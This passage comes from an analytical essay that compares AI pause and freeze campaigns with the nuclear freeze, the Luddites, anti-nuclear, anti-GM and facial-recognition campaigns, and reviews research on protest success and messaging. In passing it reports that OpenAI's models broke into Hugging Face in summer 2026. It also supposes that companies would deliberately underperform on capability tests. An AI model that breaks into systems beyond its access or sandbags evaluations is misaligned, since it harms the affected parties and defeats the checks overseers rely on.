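The wording of the resolutions fits this account well, and so does some of the timing. Wittner says that press coverage fell rapidly after 1983, so Mondale's defeat in November 1984 cannot be the whole explanation. American military spending was still rising and the new missiles were arriving in Europe, which suggests that Reagan's words reassured people more than his actions did. But a simpler explanation, that journalists grew bored with the freeze and volunteers got tired, also fits. Meyer thinks explanations based on fatigue miss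 how movements interact with government, but for this campaign we would expect smaller crowds in 1984 under either explanation.

It is also unclear what the campaign should have done instead. If its leaders had rejected Kennedy's text, they would have kept their demand intact but probably would have had no Senate resolution.

### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

Wittner considers the campaign a success even though no government enacted its demand. Wittner's best evidence is the change in Reagan's language. In October 1981, Reagan talked publicly about the possibility of a limited nuclear war in Europe. In April 1982, a few weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He told protesters, "I'm with you."

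Wittner also cites the memoirs of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state. In autumn 1983 Reagan told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The idea horrified Shultz, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence. But Reagan had wanted this for decades, and Peterson traces the wish to 1945, when Reagan, then an actor, belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons. The protests may therefore explain only why he raised the idea when he did.

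Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The memos show officials treating the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election and not seriously considering it as a policy. This is a fair point about 1982, though many of the memos came from public relations staff, who would have written about public relations in any case. The memos also end years before the treaties Wittner has in mind.

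Those treaties are the weakest part of Wittner's case. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles. A freeze would have left the Soviet ones in place. The treaty looked more like Reagan's "zero option" of 1981, an offer to cancel the American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. Reagan made that offer when the large protests were in Europe and the American campaign was still small.

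Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, said that his policies drew on the demands of scientists, doctors and antiwar organisations. He met leaders of the freeze campaign, but also many other activists, so the campaign's influence is hard to isolate. Kemper credits a mixture of protest, opposition politics and diplomacy.

Meyer's test for such disputes is to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protest, since officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them. Reagan's change of language passes, because it came quickly and nothing else obvious had changed. The cutback in the MX missile program also passes, though more modestly. The government built fewer missiles than planned, and more slowly, which Meyer attributes partly to campaigns that wanted none. The 1987 treaty does not clearly pass, because a new Soviet leader explains so much of it. Historians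 could settle the matter only with records of officials changing a negotiating position because they feared the freeze campaign.

Meyer's two judgements are compatible. Politicians can remove the substance of a demand and still become more cautious because so many people supported it. On his blog, Politics Outdoors (2026), Meyer adds that movements get no credit for such changes unless their organisers claim it. Claiming it is awkward for organisers who promised their supporters a freeze.

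### Would an AI freeze work the same way?

The Freeze AI organisers copied the simplicity of Forsberg's demand but not its call for both rivals to stop, which she thought would win over the public. A notice for a workshop at MIT, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), says the October walkout demanded a pause in AI development "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". That condition does not depend on China, so opponents can object that America would stop while its rival carried on, an objection the nuclear campaign avoided. PauseAI's call for a global treaty and Stop the AI Race's call for an agreement between Trump and Xi are closer to Forsberg's proposal.

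The two governments that would have had to agree to a freeze in the 1980s owned the weapons themselves. Most advanced AI is built by private companies, and there are more of them than there were superpowers. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a government can fine or close a company, whereas neither superpower could force the other to comply. If Washington and Beijing agreed to a freeze, each could impose it on its own companies, though they would still have to deal with companies that moved elsewhere. Nuclear power, which companies also built under government regulation, may be a closer comparison in this respect. *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented* (Capelouto, 2026) uses old newspapers to draw parallels between that debate and the one about AI, but also finds limits to the analogy.

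Verification would be harder. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, but inspectors could not easily count warheads in storage. Campaigners for a test ban recognised that the US government would want safeguards, such as guaranteed access to test sites, before it believed that each side could check on the other.

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to missiles. *One year of PauseAI UK* argues that a pause is enforceable because so few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps check how much computing a company used. That would limit large training runs, but engineers could still get more out of existing models by giving them better tools or more time to work on a problem, so a freeze on chips or training could hold while AI became more capable. Freezing capability itself would require agreed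 tests, and companies would have a reason to do badly on them.

Forsberg could also argue that a freeze would be fair because the US and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal. An AI freeze would preserve whatever lead one country or company had when it began. The leader might accept that, but a competitor a few months behind would have good reason to refuse or to delay until it caught up.

AI campaigners have one advantage over the freeze campaign, because a town can stop a data centre. Meyer points out that state and local officials had no direct power over nuclear weapons, so the freeze's hundreds of local victories could only put pressure on Washington.

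The two campaigns also planned their growth differently. The table sets the plan that Forsberg and Sommaripa drew up beside Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*.

| Stage | Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Irreplaceable, 2026–30 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Win over peace organisations | Turn existing anger about AI into a mass base |
| Second | Win over major interest groups | Bring groups together to write a shared federal agenda |
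| Third | Persuade the wider public | Press candidates in the 2028 elections |
| Fourth | Take the issue into elections | Press a new president and Congress to pass laws in 2029 |
| End point | A freeze by both superpowers | Binding rules in force by 1 January 2030 |

Forsberg settled the demand and then looked for people who agreed with it. Irreplaceable is recruiting people first and plans to settle its legislative agenda in 2027. This gives its partners more say, but they will have to negotiate the details after marching under the word "freeze".

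Irreplaceable's plan is also milder than its slogan. The plan is for candidates in 2028 to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", and its goal is a legal barrier against dangerous AI development, which need not stop other AI development. Kennedy and the House had to weaken Forsberg's demand before most politicians could safely support it, but a candidate in 2028 could endorse a slowdown without weakening it and still vote for new data centres, much as Democrats in 1984 supported both a freeze and new missiles.

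## How did demands change in other campaigns against technologies?

Many politicians were willing to adopt the nuclear freeze campaign's slogan. The framework knitters of the English Midlands, who took their complaints to Parliament in 1812, got much less support from politicians. Opponents of nuclear power, genetically modified crops and facial recognition have each won a halt somewhere, but seldom everything they wanted.

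### The framework knitters, 1811–1819

PauseAI's leaders worry about looking like Luddites because the word has come to mean people who hate machines. The original Luddites in Nottinghamshire made stockings on a machine, the knitting frame, which was by then more than 200 years old. They objected to employers who cut pay and used the frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from a wide sheet of knitted fabric and sewn together, which the knitters thought were ruining the trade's reputation. Their first demand was that these employers stop, and from 1811 gangs took hammers to the frames of those who refused.

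The government responded with a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. The Commons debated it on 17 February 1812, according to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*. Hansard also records that some peers protested in March that the bill applied the death penalty "indiscriminately and by wholesale" to offences that differed in motive and guilt, but Parliament passed the bill.

That same winter, a committee of knitters led by Gravenor Henson began lobbying for a law to regulate the whole trade. The threat of hanging was a good reason to use legal means. Competition was another reason to seek a law, because an employer who kept paying the old rates would lose business to those who paid less. Historians disagree about how many people both broke frames and supported the committee.

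The knitters' bill was before the Commons on 21 July 1812, and the Lords rejected it in a single afternoon three days later. Luddite Bicentenary's *24th July 1812* (2012) reprints the debate. The Earl of Lauderdale objected to two parts. One would have interfered in bargains over pay, and he argued that employers who had to pay a minimum wage would dismiss their workers whenever trade was slack. The other would have banned a cheap product that sold well at home and abroad, which he compared to banning worsted stockings in the hope that everybody would buy silk.

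Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, added that Britain owed its commercial superiority to machinery. But as Lauderdale described it, the bill would have restricted pay and products, not machines, so Liverpool was partly answering the frame-breakers rather than the committee. All four peers who spoke opposed the bill, though three praised the good intentions behind it. The Lords then killed the bill by postponing it for three months.

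Another framework knitters' bill reached both Houses of Parliament in 1819, according to Hansard's *Frame-Work Knitters Bill*. In the 1840s a royal commission was still hearing complaints about cut-ups.

### Nuclear power and Kitschelt's four democracies

Campaigns against nuclear power usually began with neighbours who wanted to stop one reactor, and many later demanded a halt to a whole national programme. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany to find out why movements with similar aims behaved so differently.

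*Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) explains the two features used in the comparison, the openness of a political system and the strength of a state. A political system is open if it has many parties, a legislature independent of the executive, competing interest groups, and workable ways to form coalitions around new demands. A state is strong if it can carry out its decisions. Centralised administration and control over the economy help it do so, while independent courts make this harder.

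Kitschelt expected campaigners to work through institutions in open systems and to confront the authorities in closed ones. The table compares these predictions, as Honda summarises them, with what happened.

| Country | System | State | Expected protest | Expected change in policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Through institutions | Large | In 1980 voters chose to build six more reactors and close them all later |
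| United States | Open | Weak | Through institutions | Small | Utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978 |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontational | Small | By 1988 nuclear power's share of electricity slightly exceeded the 1974 plan |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontational | Small | By 1988 it had reached 72% of the planned share |

France fits the prediction best. Sweden's campaigners got a national vote, but the country also got more reactors, while the American and West German nuclear programmes shrank more than "small" suggests. One reason is that a weak state may be unable either to adopt a new energy policy or to finish carrying out the old one, so opponents can win by delaying it.

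Dorothy Nelkin's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, published in Resources, describes such a delay in West Germany, where courts had in effect imposed a moratorium until the government could dispose of nuclear waste. After more than 50,000 people demonstrated against a planned waste site at Gorleben in 1979, the state's premier said the government could not proceed against such opposition. Kitschelt warned against giving the courts too much credit, because no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But a suspended licence can cost a builder a lot of money even if a higher court later restores it.

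Honda reports a more basic criticism, that fixed features of a state cannot explain why a movement changes over time. French institutions were about as closed in 1985 as in 1975, but in that time the French movement went from leading Europe to near collapse. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak describe how French protesters helped occupy a reactor site in 1975 at Wyhl, just across the German border. The Germans eventually stopped that reactor. By the end of the 1980s, German activists dominated the few remaining protests at French reactor sites. The French Socialists took office in 1981 and continued the nuclear programme, which left opponents without a major party on their side. But in West Germany, the Social Democrats called in 1986 for an end to nuclear power within ten years.

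The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave all these movements the same new argument. Officials on the German side of one Rhine bridge forbade children to play on the grass, while French officials across the river said that lettuces much like those on the German side were harmless. Protest surged in West Germany, where people were already campaigning against a reprocessing plant. In the Netherlands, the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, and the few rallies drew only dozens of people.

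Koopmans and Duyvendak also suggest that public opinion followed the results of the campaigns, because people stop regarding something as a problem once they find they cannot change it. In 1978 slightly more French people found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than found it worthwhile, and by 1987 the balance had reversed. Danish opinion moved sharply against nuclear power over the same years, which fits their explanation because Denmark's parliament had dropped nuclear power in 1985. The Italian case fits less well, since Italians turned against nuclear power before the November 1987 referendum that led to the closure of their reactors, and Chernobyl is a simpler explanation.

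Anti-nuclear movements found it easier to prevent new reactors than to close old ones. A Dutch campaign to shut the country's two working plants failed in 1981, and the movement mostly dissolved afterwards. But the Netherlands built almost none of the new nuclear capacity it had planned. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* found a similar difference across 18 countries.

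### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European groups asked for tighter rules on genetic engineering in the 1980s, when most people had never heard of it. Their demands became stronger after American genetically modified (GM) soya arrived in 1996. Exporters had mixed it with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it, and many campaigners first asked for separate shipments and labels. Within about three years, the main demand was a moratorium.

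Two events unrelated to soya helped opponents of GM food. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to humans. This gave people a reason to distrust officials who vouched for new foods. The following February, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

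The moratorium suited people with different complaints because none of them had to accept another group's remedy yet. Consumer groups worried about health, while environmentalists worried about modified genes spreading to wild plants. Small farmers did not want to depend on a few seed companies, above all Monsanto. Labels might have satisfied many of the consumers but would not have addressed the farmers' concern.

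Campaigners against GM food had one of their biggest successes when Britain's main supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. Although Monsanto could ignore angry shoppers, it could not make supermarkets buy the ingredients. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argued in 2004 that the structure of the food industry made this success possible, because supermarkets competed for customers' trust and had little to gain from GM ingredients.

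Governments also had ways to refuse GM crops. In 1997 Austria banned a GM maize that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing their origin. Under the EU's voting rules, five were enough to stall approvals, so campaigners did not need to persuade a majority.

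The EU passed those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004, ending the moratorium. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel sided largely with the United States, Canada and Argentina, which had complained about the delay. But European farmers still planted few GM crops. In 2018 they grew little more than 100,000 hectares, compared with over 70 million in the United States. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules.

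The refusal also had a large gap, because European farms kept feeding imported GM soya to animals and the EU does not require a label on meat, milk or eggs from those animals.

The biotechnology industry had a good case on health. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than non-GM foods. Farmers' complaint about dependence on seed companies does not depend on whether GM foods are safe to eat, but it was probably not the reason supermarkets removed them.

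### Facial recognition

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*, the ban was part of a wider law that also required departments to write policies for surveillance technology and get the city supervisors' approval to use it. Several other places already required such approval but had not banned facial recognition.

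Berkeley began requiring approval for surveillance technology in 2018, and in October 2019 it considered adding a ban on facial recognition. The City of Berkeley (2019) argued that using the software to identify people en masse conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and removes the human and judicial checks that the warrant system depends on. If that is right, neither an approval procedure nor better software can make the technology acceptable.

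Campaigners often tell a simpler story, in which an injustice led to a ban. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* credits San Francisco's ban on facial recognition to outrage over Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after the software misidentified him. But that arrest came in January 2020, eight months after the ban. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the law to the false arrest of Denise Green. A licence-plate reader had mistaken her car for a stolen one, so her case did not involve facial recognition.

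San Francisco gave up little when it banned police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. The police had tested the technology between 2013 and 2017 but were not using it, and businesses and residents could carry on using it (TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*). The supervisors also accepted some amendments from the police. Daniel Castro of ITIF, the think tank that later opposed the ban on superintelligence, still objected. He argued that the software would help police find suspects and missing people faster, and said the city was "more at risk of becoming Cuba than China" (Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*).

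The demand for bans on facial recognition then spread and widened. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* lets a council substitute a different surveillance technology, as long as it rewrites the findings that justify the ban. In 2020 Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. Baltimore's council also moved against personal and business use, according to headlines in the trade magazine SDM. However, its 2021 ordinance was due to lapse after about a year and a half unless the council renewed it.

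Other places made exceptions to their bans on facial recognition or later loosened them. Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17–2 to ban the technology in December 2020 but let police keep using it to investigate human trafficking, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020). New Orleans banned police use the same month, then allowed it for violent crimes in 2022 after murders rose. Also in 2022, Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with rules for that use. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that New Orleans officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules did not allow such alerts.

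The campaign is still winning bans, however. In February 2026, Milwaukee's police department banned facial recognition "for now" after more than 60 residents came to a hearing (Holmes, 2026, *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*). Nadiyah Johnson, who runs a local technology organisation, cited federal tests in which false matches were up to 100 times more common for Black people. Developers might reduce those errors, but Johnson also said that "guardrails do not fix the core problem", because surveillance systems tend to expand to cover more people. She and other speakers also complained about licence-plate cameras, the technology in the Denise Green case, according to Route Fifty's reprint of the story.

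### What the four cases have in common

| Campaign | First demand | Later demand | Likely causes of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework knitters | Particular employers stop cutting pay and making cut-ups | A law for the whole trade | Competition between employers; the death penalty for frame-breaking | Rejected by the Lords |
| Nuclear power | Stop one reactor | Halt or close a national programme | Plans for more reactors; early victories; support from parties | Ranged from no reactors in Denmark to a completed programme in France |
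| GM crops in Europe | Safety rules, then labels | A moratorium on approvals | Mixed imports; distrust after mad cow disease | No new approvals for about five years; very little planting since |
| Facial recognition | Approval by elected officials | A ban on city use, sometimes private use too | The belief that no procedure could make mass identification acceptable | Bans in some cities, with exceptions and reversals |

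Opponents of GM crops and facial recognition asked for rules before they asked for a halt. Most groups that fear superintelligence began by asking for a halt, and several have since added milder requests. The knitters moved from sabotage to seeking regulation, which was a milder method but would have affected many more employers.

These cases cannot show how often campaigns win or which kind of demand works best. They were chosen because people remember them, and most failed campaigns are forgotten. They also differ in so many ways that almost any pattern could be a coincidence. Kitschelt's study has the same weakness, because it has only one country for each combination of open or closed and strong or weak political system. Any other difference between France and Sweden could explain their results equally well. Kolb complains that nearly all comparisons of anti-nuclear movements use some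 of the same four countries.

Subject to that caution, the halts all came where an institution could refuse the technology without waiting for others to agree. European governments could withhold approval, supermarkets could choose their suppliers, and city councils could tell their own departments what not to use. French towns near planned reactors had no such power, because the central government decided whether to build them.

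Among the bodies able to refuse a technology, those that did so generally had little to lose. Supermarkets could buy ordinary soya, and San Francisco's police were not using the software the city banned. Nelkin observed that only countries without a nuclear industry of their own, such as Austria and the Netherlands, kept the option of renouncing nuclear power. Hosiery merchants in 1812 could have stopped selling cut-ups, but their customers liked cheap stockings.

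### Can anyone refuse AI in the same way?

Local governments can restrict AI to some extent by rejecting data centres and declining to buy AI for their own staff, as they did with facial recognition. Consumer boycotts are less promising. GM soya offered European shoppers almost nothing, whereas many people like using chatbots and many companies save money with AI. Companies also build AI into software their customers already own, so there is often no separate product to boycott.

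A country can try to block AI within its borders. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Italians could get around the block with software that hid their location. OpenAI restored the service after giving users more information and control over their data. The order led to changes in the product but did not affect the training of the next model.

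Refusal also protects people from only some kinds of harm. A French shopper could avoid eating GM food however much of it farmers planted in Iowa. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition protects residents from its use by their own police, even if every other city uses it. But someone in France who fears that people will lose control of AI is no safer if France refuses a model trained in Texas.

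A large market can change what producers elsewhere do. Monsanto shelved a GM wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their crop. If Europe refused to buy advanced AI, American companies might also find it less profitable to develop. But European bakers could easily buy other wheat, while European businesses that gave up advanced AI would have to compete with foreign firms that used it.

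## Do narrow or moderate demands succeed more often?

Researchers can estimate a campaigner's chances of success only from a sample that includes forgotten failures. The sociologist William Gamson assembled one for *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which covers 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945.

### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. It won new advantages if those people got benefits it had sought. Twenty groups won both and 22 won neither. Five won acceptance alone, which Gamson called co-optation. ControlAI is roughly in that position in Britain, where many politicians have endorsed its statement but the government has not produced binding rules.

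Marco Giugni (1998) reports in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on what movements achieve, that groups with a single issue succeeded more often than groups with several. Gamson also looked separately at groups that wanted to replace or destroy their opponents, and found that they almost always failed.

| Aim | Groups | Won acceptance | Won new advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To displace opponents | 16 | 2 | 1 |
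| Anything else | 37 | 23 | 25 |

A demand can be strong without threatening to displace anyone. A union that wants to double wages, for example, still expects the employer to stay in business. Stop AI is the clearest case of a displacing group among AI campaigns, because it wants governments to close OpenAI. PauseAI would let companies keep selling their existing models. But the companies may see little difference between the two demands, since a firm that has borrowed heavily on the promise of better models might not survive a long pause.

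Steedly and Foley (1979) reanalysed Gamson's data in *The success of protest groups*. They confirmed that groups threatening to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, and found that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone. In Giugni's summary of their results, not trying to displace established groups mattered most, followed in order by the number of alliances, the absence of internal factions, and specific and limited goals. This ranking gives some support for widening a demand to attract allies, because the allies might matter more than the lost focus. But a wider demand may also produce factions, and avoiding factions ranked above having limited goals.

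Frey, Dietz and Kalof reanalysed Gamson's data in 1992 and again found that groups were less likely to win new advantages if they sought to displace their opponents or had factions. Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis was more damaging to Gamson's conclusions, because he argued that a group's organisation and tactics had little effect on when it succeeded, and that successes clustered around national crises. If he was right, a campaign may gain more from being ready when a crisis comes than from rewording its demand. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 prompted several bills but were a much smaller shock than a depression or a war.

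Fifty-three groups are also very few for comparing so many explanations, and recoding a handful of them could change the ranking. All 53 were active before television and most of today's professional advocacy groups existed.

### One complaint and many tactics

Alessandro Piazza and Dan Wang studied American protests against nuclear power. In *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment* (2020), they argue that protests do better when their claims are more specialised to the target and their tactics more varied. In an earlier version of the study, a chapter of Piazza's doctoral thesis, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016), a protest counted as successful if the company cancelled a planned reactor. Protests that made fewer claims were more likely to succeed, and varied tactics helped most when the claims were few. Protests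 were less likely to succeed where other protests were advancing different claims.

Cancellation is a much clearer measure of success than "new advantages". But American utilities cancelled dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s partly because electricity use was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive, so protesters who opposed a project already in trouble would look more effective than they were.

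Wang recommends combining a varied coalition with one shared grievance in *Successful Protests Require Diversity and Focus* (Columbia Business School, 2020). He thought the protests after the police killing of George Floyd had both. The Women's March of 2017 had taken up causes further from its core, such as climate change, and he thought the resulting divisions helped explain why little political action followed. He cited the Minneapolis City Council's efforts to dismantle its police department as an early result of the Floyd protests. In November 2021, the city's voters rejected a plan to replace the department. The protesters shared a grievance about police violence but had never agreed whether to abolish police departments, cut their budgets or retrain their officers.

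Irreplaceable's Freeze AI coalition has the opposite arrangement, with many grievances and one slogan. If coalitions stay together because their members share a grievance, the slogan may not be enough to hold this one together.

Protests that combine several movements may have a different advantage. In *Tactical Innovation in Protest*, work he later published with the sociologist Sarah Soule, Wang (2013) analysed more than 23,000 American protest events between 1960 and 1995. Events that brought different movements together tended to combine tactics in new ways, while events staged by more isolated movements were more likely to introduce entirely new tactics. The London march of February 2026 was a modest example of combined tactics, since it ended with a public assembly.

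Wang measured novelty, not success. But varied tactics were associated with success in the nuclear study, so taking up several issues could hurt a protest directly and help it indirectly by making its tactics more varied. Neither study can show which effect is larger.

### How people respond to grievances

In experiments for *The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (2014), Kelly Bergstrand gave similar people different grievances and compared their reactions. People judged losing something to be more unjust and more important than missing a gain, and they were more willing to take part in activism about it. They similarly reacted more strongly to harm that someone had caused by acting than to harm that someone had failed to prevent, and they blamed the perpetrator more for it.

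By this evidence, "they are taking our water" should recruit more people than "the government has not written safety standards", even if the missing standards matter more. Demands to stop somebody from doing something may also recruit better than demands to set something up. However, Bergstrand's participants only said what they would be willing to do, and a movement that recruits more people may still be far from winning a new law.

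People's sense of their own power also affects how much change they want. Researchers prompted some of 1,500 residents of two South African townships to feel more able to change things, then asked all of them which protests they would support. The residents who had been prompted were more supportive of protests that sought large changes for many people, apparently because they had become more inclined to blame the system for their problems. Large demands were rare in practice. In a sample of 500 South African protests from 2011 and 2013, about 85% targeted local authorities.

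The experiment suggests that a small victory might make people want more, by showing them that protest works. Campaigners who call a disclosure law a first step are hoping for this effect. But the prompts were meant to change people's feelings only briefly, and nobody in the experiment had won anything.

### Do radicals help moderates?

A strong demand that no government will grant might still help a group that asks for less. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines reported that moderate American civil-rights organisations received more money from outside donors as other Black groups became more militant in the 1960s. He called the influence of radicals on moderates, whether good or bad, the radical flank effect. Donors had many other reasons to give during that decade, so his figures alone are not enough to establish that militancy caused the increase.

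In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more if the same movement also contained a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderates.

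In AI campaigns, this difference between a group's demands and its tactics means that Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would not by itself make PauseAI look moderate, but Stop AI's blockades might. The blockades are milder than the property destruction and violence in the experiments, so their effect could be smaller.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside an experiment. They surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. But a United Nations climate conference took place the same month, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests.

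The radicals themselves may lose support. In another experiment, more disruptive tactics lowered people's opinion of a protest and made them less likely to join it. Moderates can also lose support if the public does not distinguish them from the radicals. A voter who knows only that "anti-AI activists" blocked a door, or allegedly tried to firebomb a house, has no moderate group to compare them with. None of these studies measured whether a legislature granted either group's demand.

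### Which dangers from AI make people act?

Research on AI messages has mostly compared descriptions of the danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set.

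Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last overall, although existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for laws that would also reduce the larger risks.

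The test supports the ranking better than the explanation, because it did not measure any of those three mental habits. A survey by Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and decision-making, complicates the idea that people respond mainly to what affects them personally. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% worried more for themselves than for society. Their top three worries were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

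In a forced choice, a persuasive message can also come last because the others are even better, so the ranking doesn't show how many people each message would persuade on its own. Several people behind the study work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have a practical interest in the answer, though no obvious reason to prefer messages about jobs over messages about extinction.

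Social Change Lab used a stronger design in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores compare the harms with each other and are not percentages of readers willing to act.

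Jobs did less well in the British trial than in the American test. The two countries may differ, but the American focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a lot about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so they did not connect the danger with politics. In the British trial, anger predicted action but anxiety did not, which fits Bergstrand's finding about harms that someone can be blamed for.

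Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People may find it easier to fear a catastrophe once they can picture how it would start. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in three countries, in which stories about individual victims raised concern about AI more than statistics did.

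In the post, the founder supports the British result by noting that PauseAI's London march in February drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. But joining a march can take a day and signing a petition takes a minute, so a fair comparison would be between petitions.

Social Change Lab had warned in its Manifund funding proposal that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise people in the real world. It reduced this problem by offering participants a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) also used real petitions, on AI and jobs, in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found that people knew little about the subject but were pessimistic about jobs and wanted the government to act.

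Measuring what people do matters because opinions are a poor guide to it. In persuasion experiments, chatbots raised the share of people who signed a real petition by about 20 percentage points, but researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

Both rankings of harms also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In July and August, the research consultancy Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions to messages with a dial. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ends with future catastrophe. This worked with all four kinds of participant. Focus groups are too small to estimate how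 many voters would agree, but the result suggests that campaigners might do better to mention catastrophe last than to leave it out.

These tests are evidence about frames, and none compared a pause, a ban and a disclosure law as demands. A campaign can combine an alarming frame with a modest demand, as ControlAI's British statement does. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that by 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters in Britain's legislatures, including 93 at Westminster, mostly gained through unsolicited approaches. Politicians who have met experts may respond to warnings of extinction differently from people reading a paragraph in a survey. One of PauseAI's Australian organisers wrote under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that the group's organisers there also keep to extinction when they talk to politicians and journalists.

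### What happened in 43 disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues studied the actual demands made in 43 disputes over AI. They classified the results as help for individuals, changes to a system, wider reforms, or little change. Four disputes ended within a year, including those over the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020 and a Stanford system for allocating COVID-19 vaccines. In each, people could see the harm and identify who had caused it, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. The British government, for example, could go back to teachers' assessments.

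The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter produced little. Pi and colleagues call its demand broad and note that the harms lay in the future and that a pause threatened the industry's commercial plans. Breadth seems the least important of these three features. The Google employees' demand over Project Nimbus was very narrow and still failed, because it conflicted with a contract. The students' demand about exam grades affected hundreds of thousands of people, yet the government gave in within days.

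For cases like the pause letter, Pi and colleagues suggest building up evidence and procedural safeguards before demanding that anyone withdraw a system. This advice is sensible if there is time to gather evidence, but people who expect the first serious loss of control to be irreversible have an obvious reason to reject it.

Pi and colleagues chose their 43 cases for variety, so the sample cannot show how often demands succeed. They also relied on public sources, which leaves out disputes that never became public. If companies often settle small complaints privately, small demands succeed more often than the study suggests.

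### Why modest demands may look better than they are

A more serious problem with all these comparisons of real campaigns is that campaigners choose their demands. A group that knows a minister is willing to grant a reporting rule may ask for one and get it. A group with no hope of being heard may decide it has nothing to lose by demanding a total ban. The first group will win more often even if the size of the demand makes no difference.

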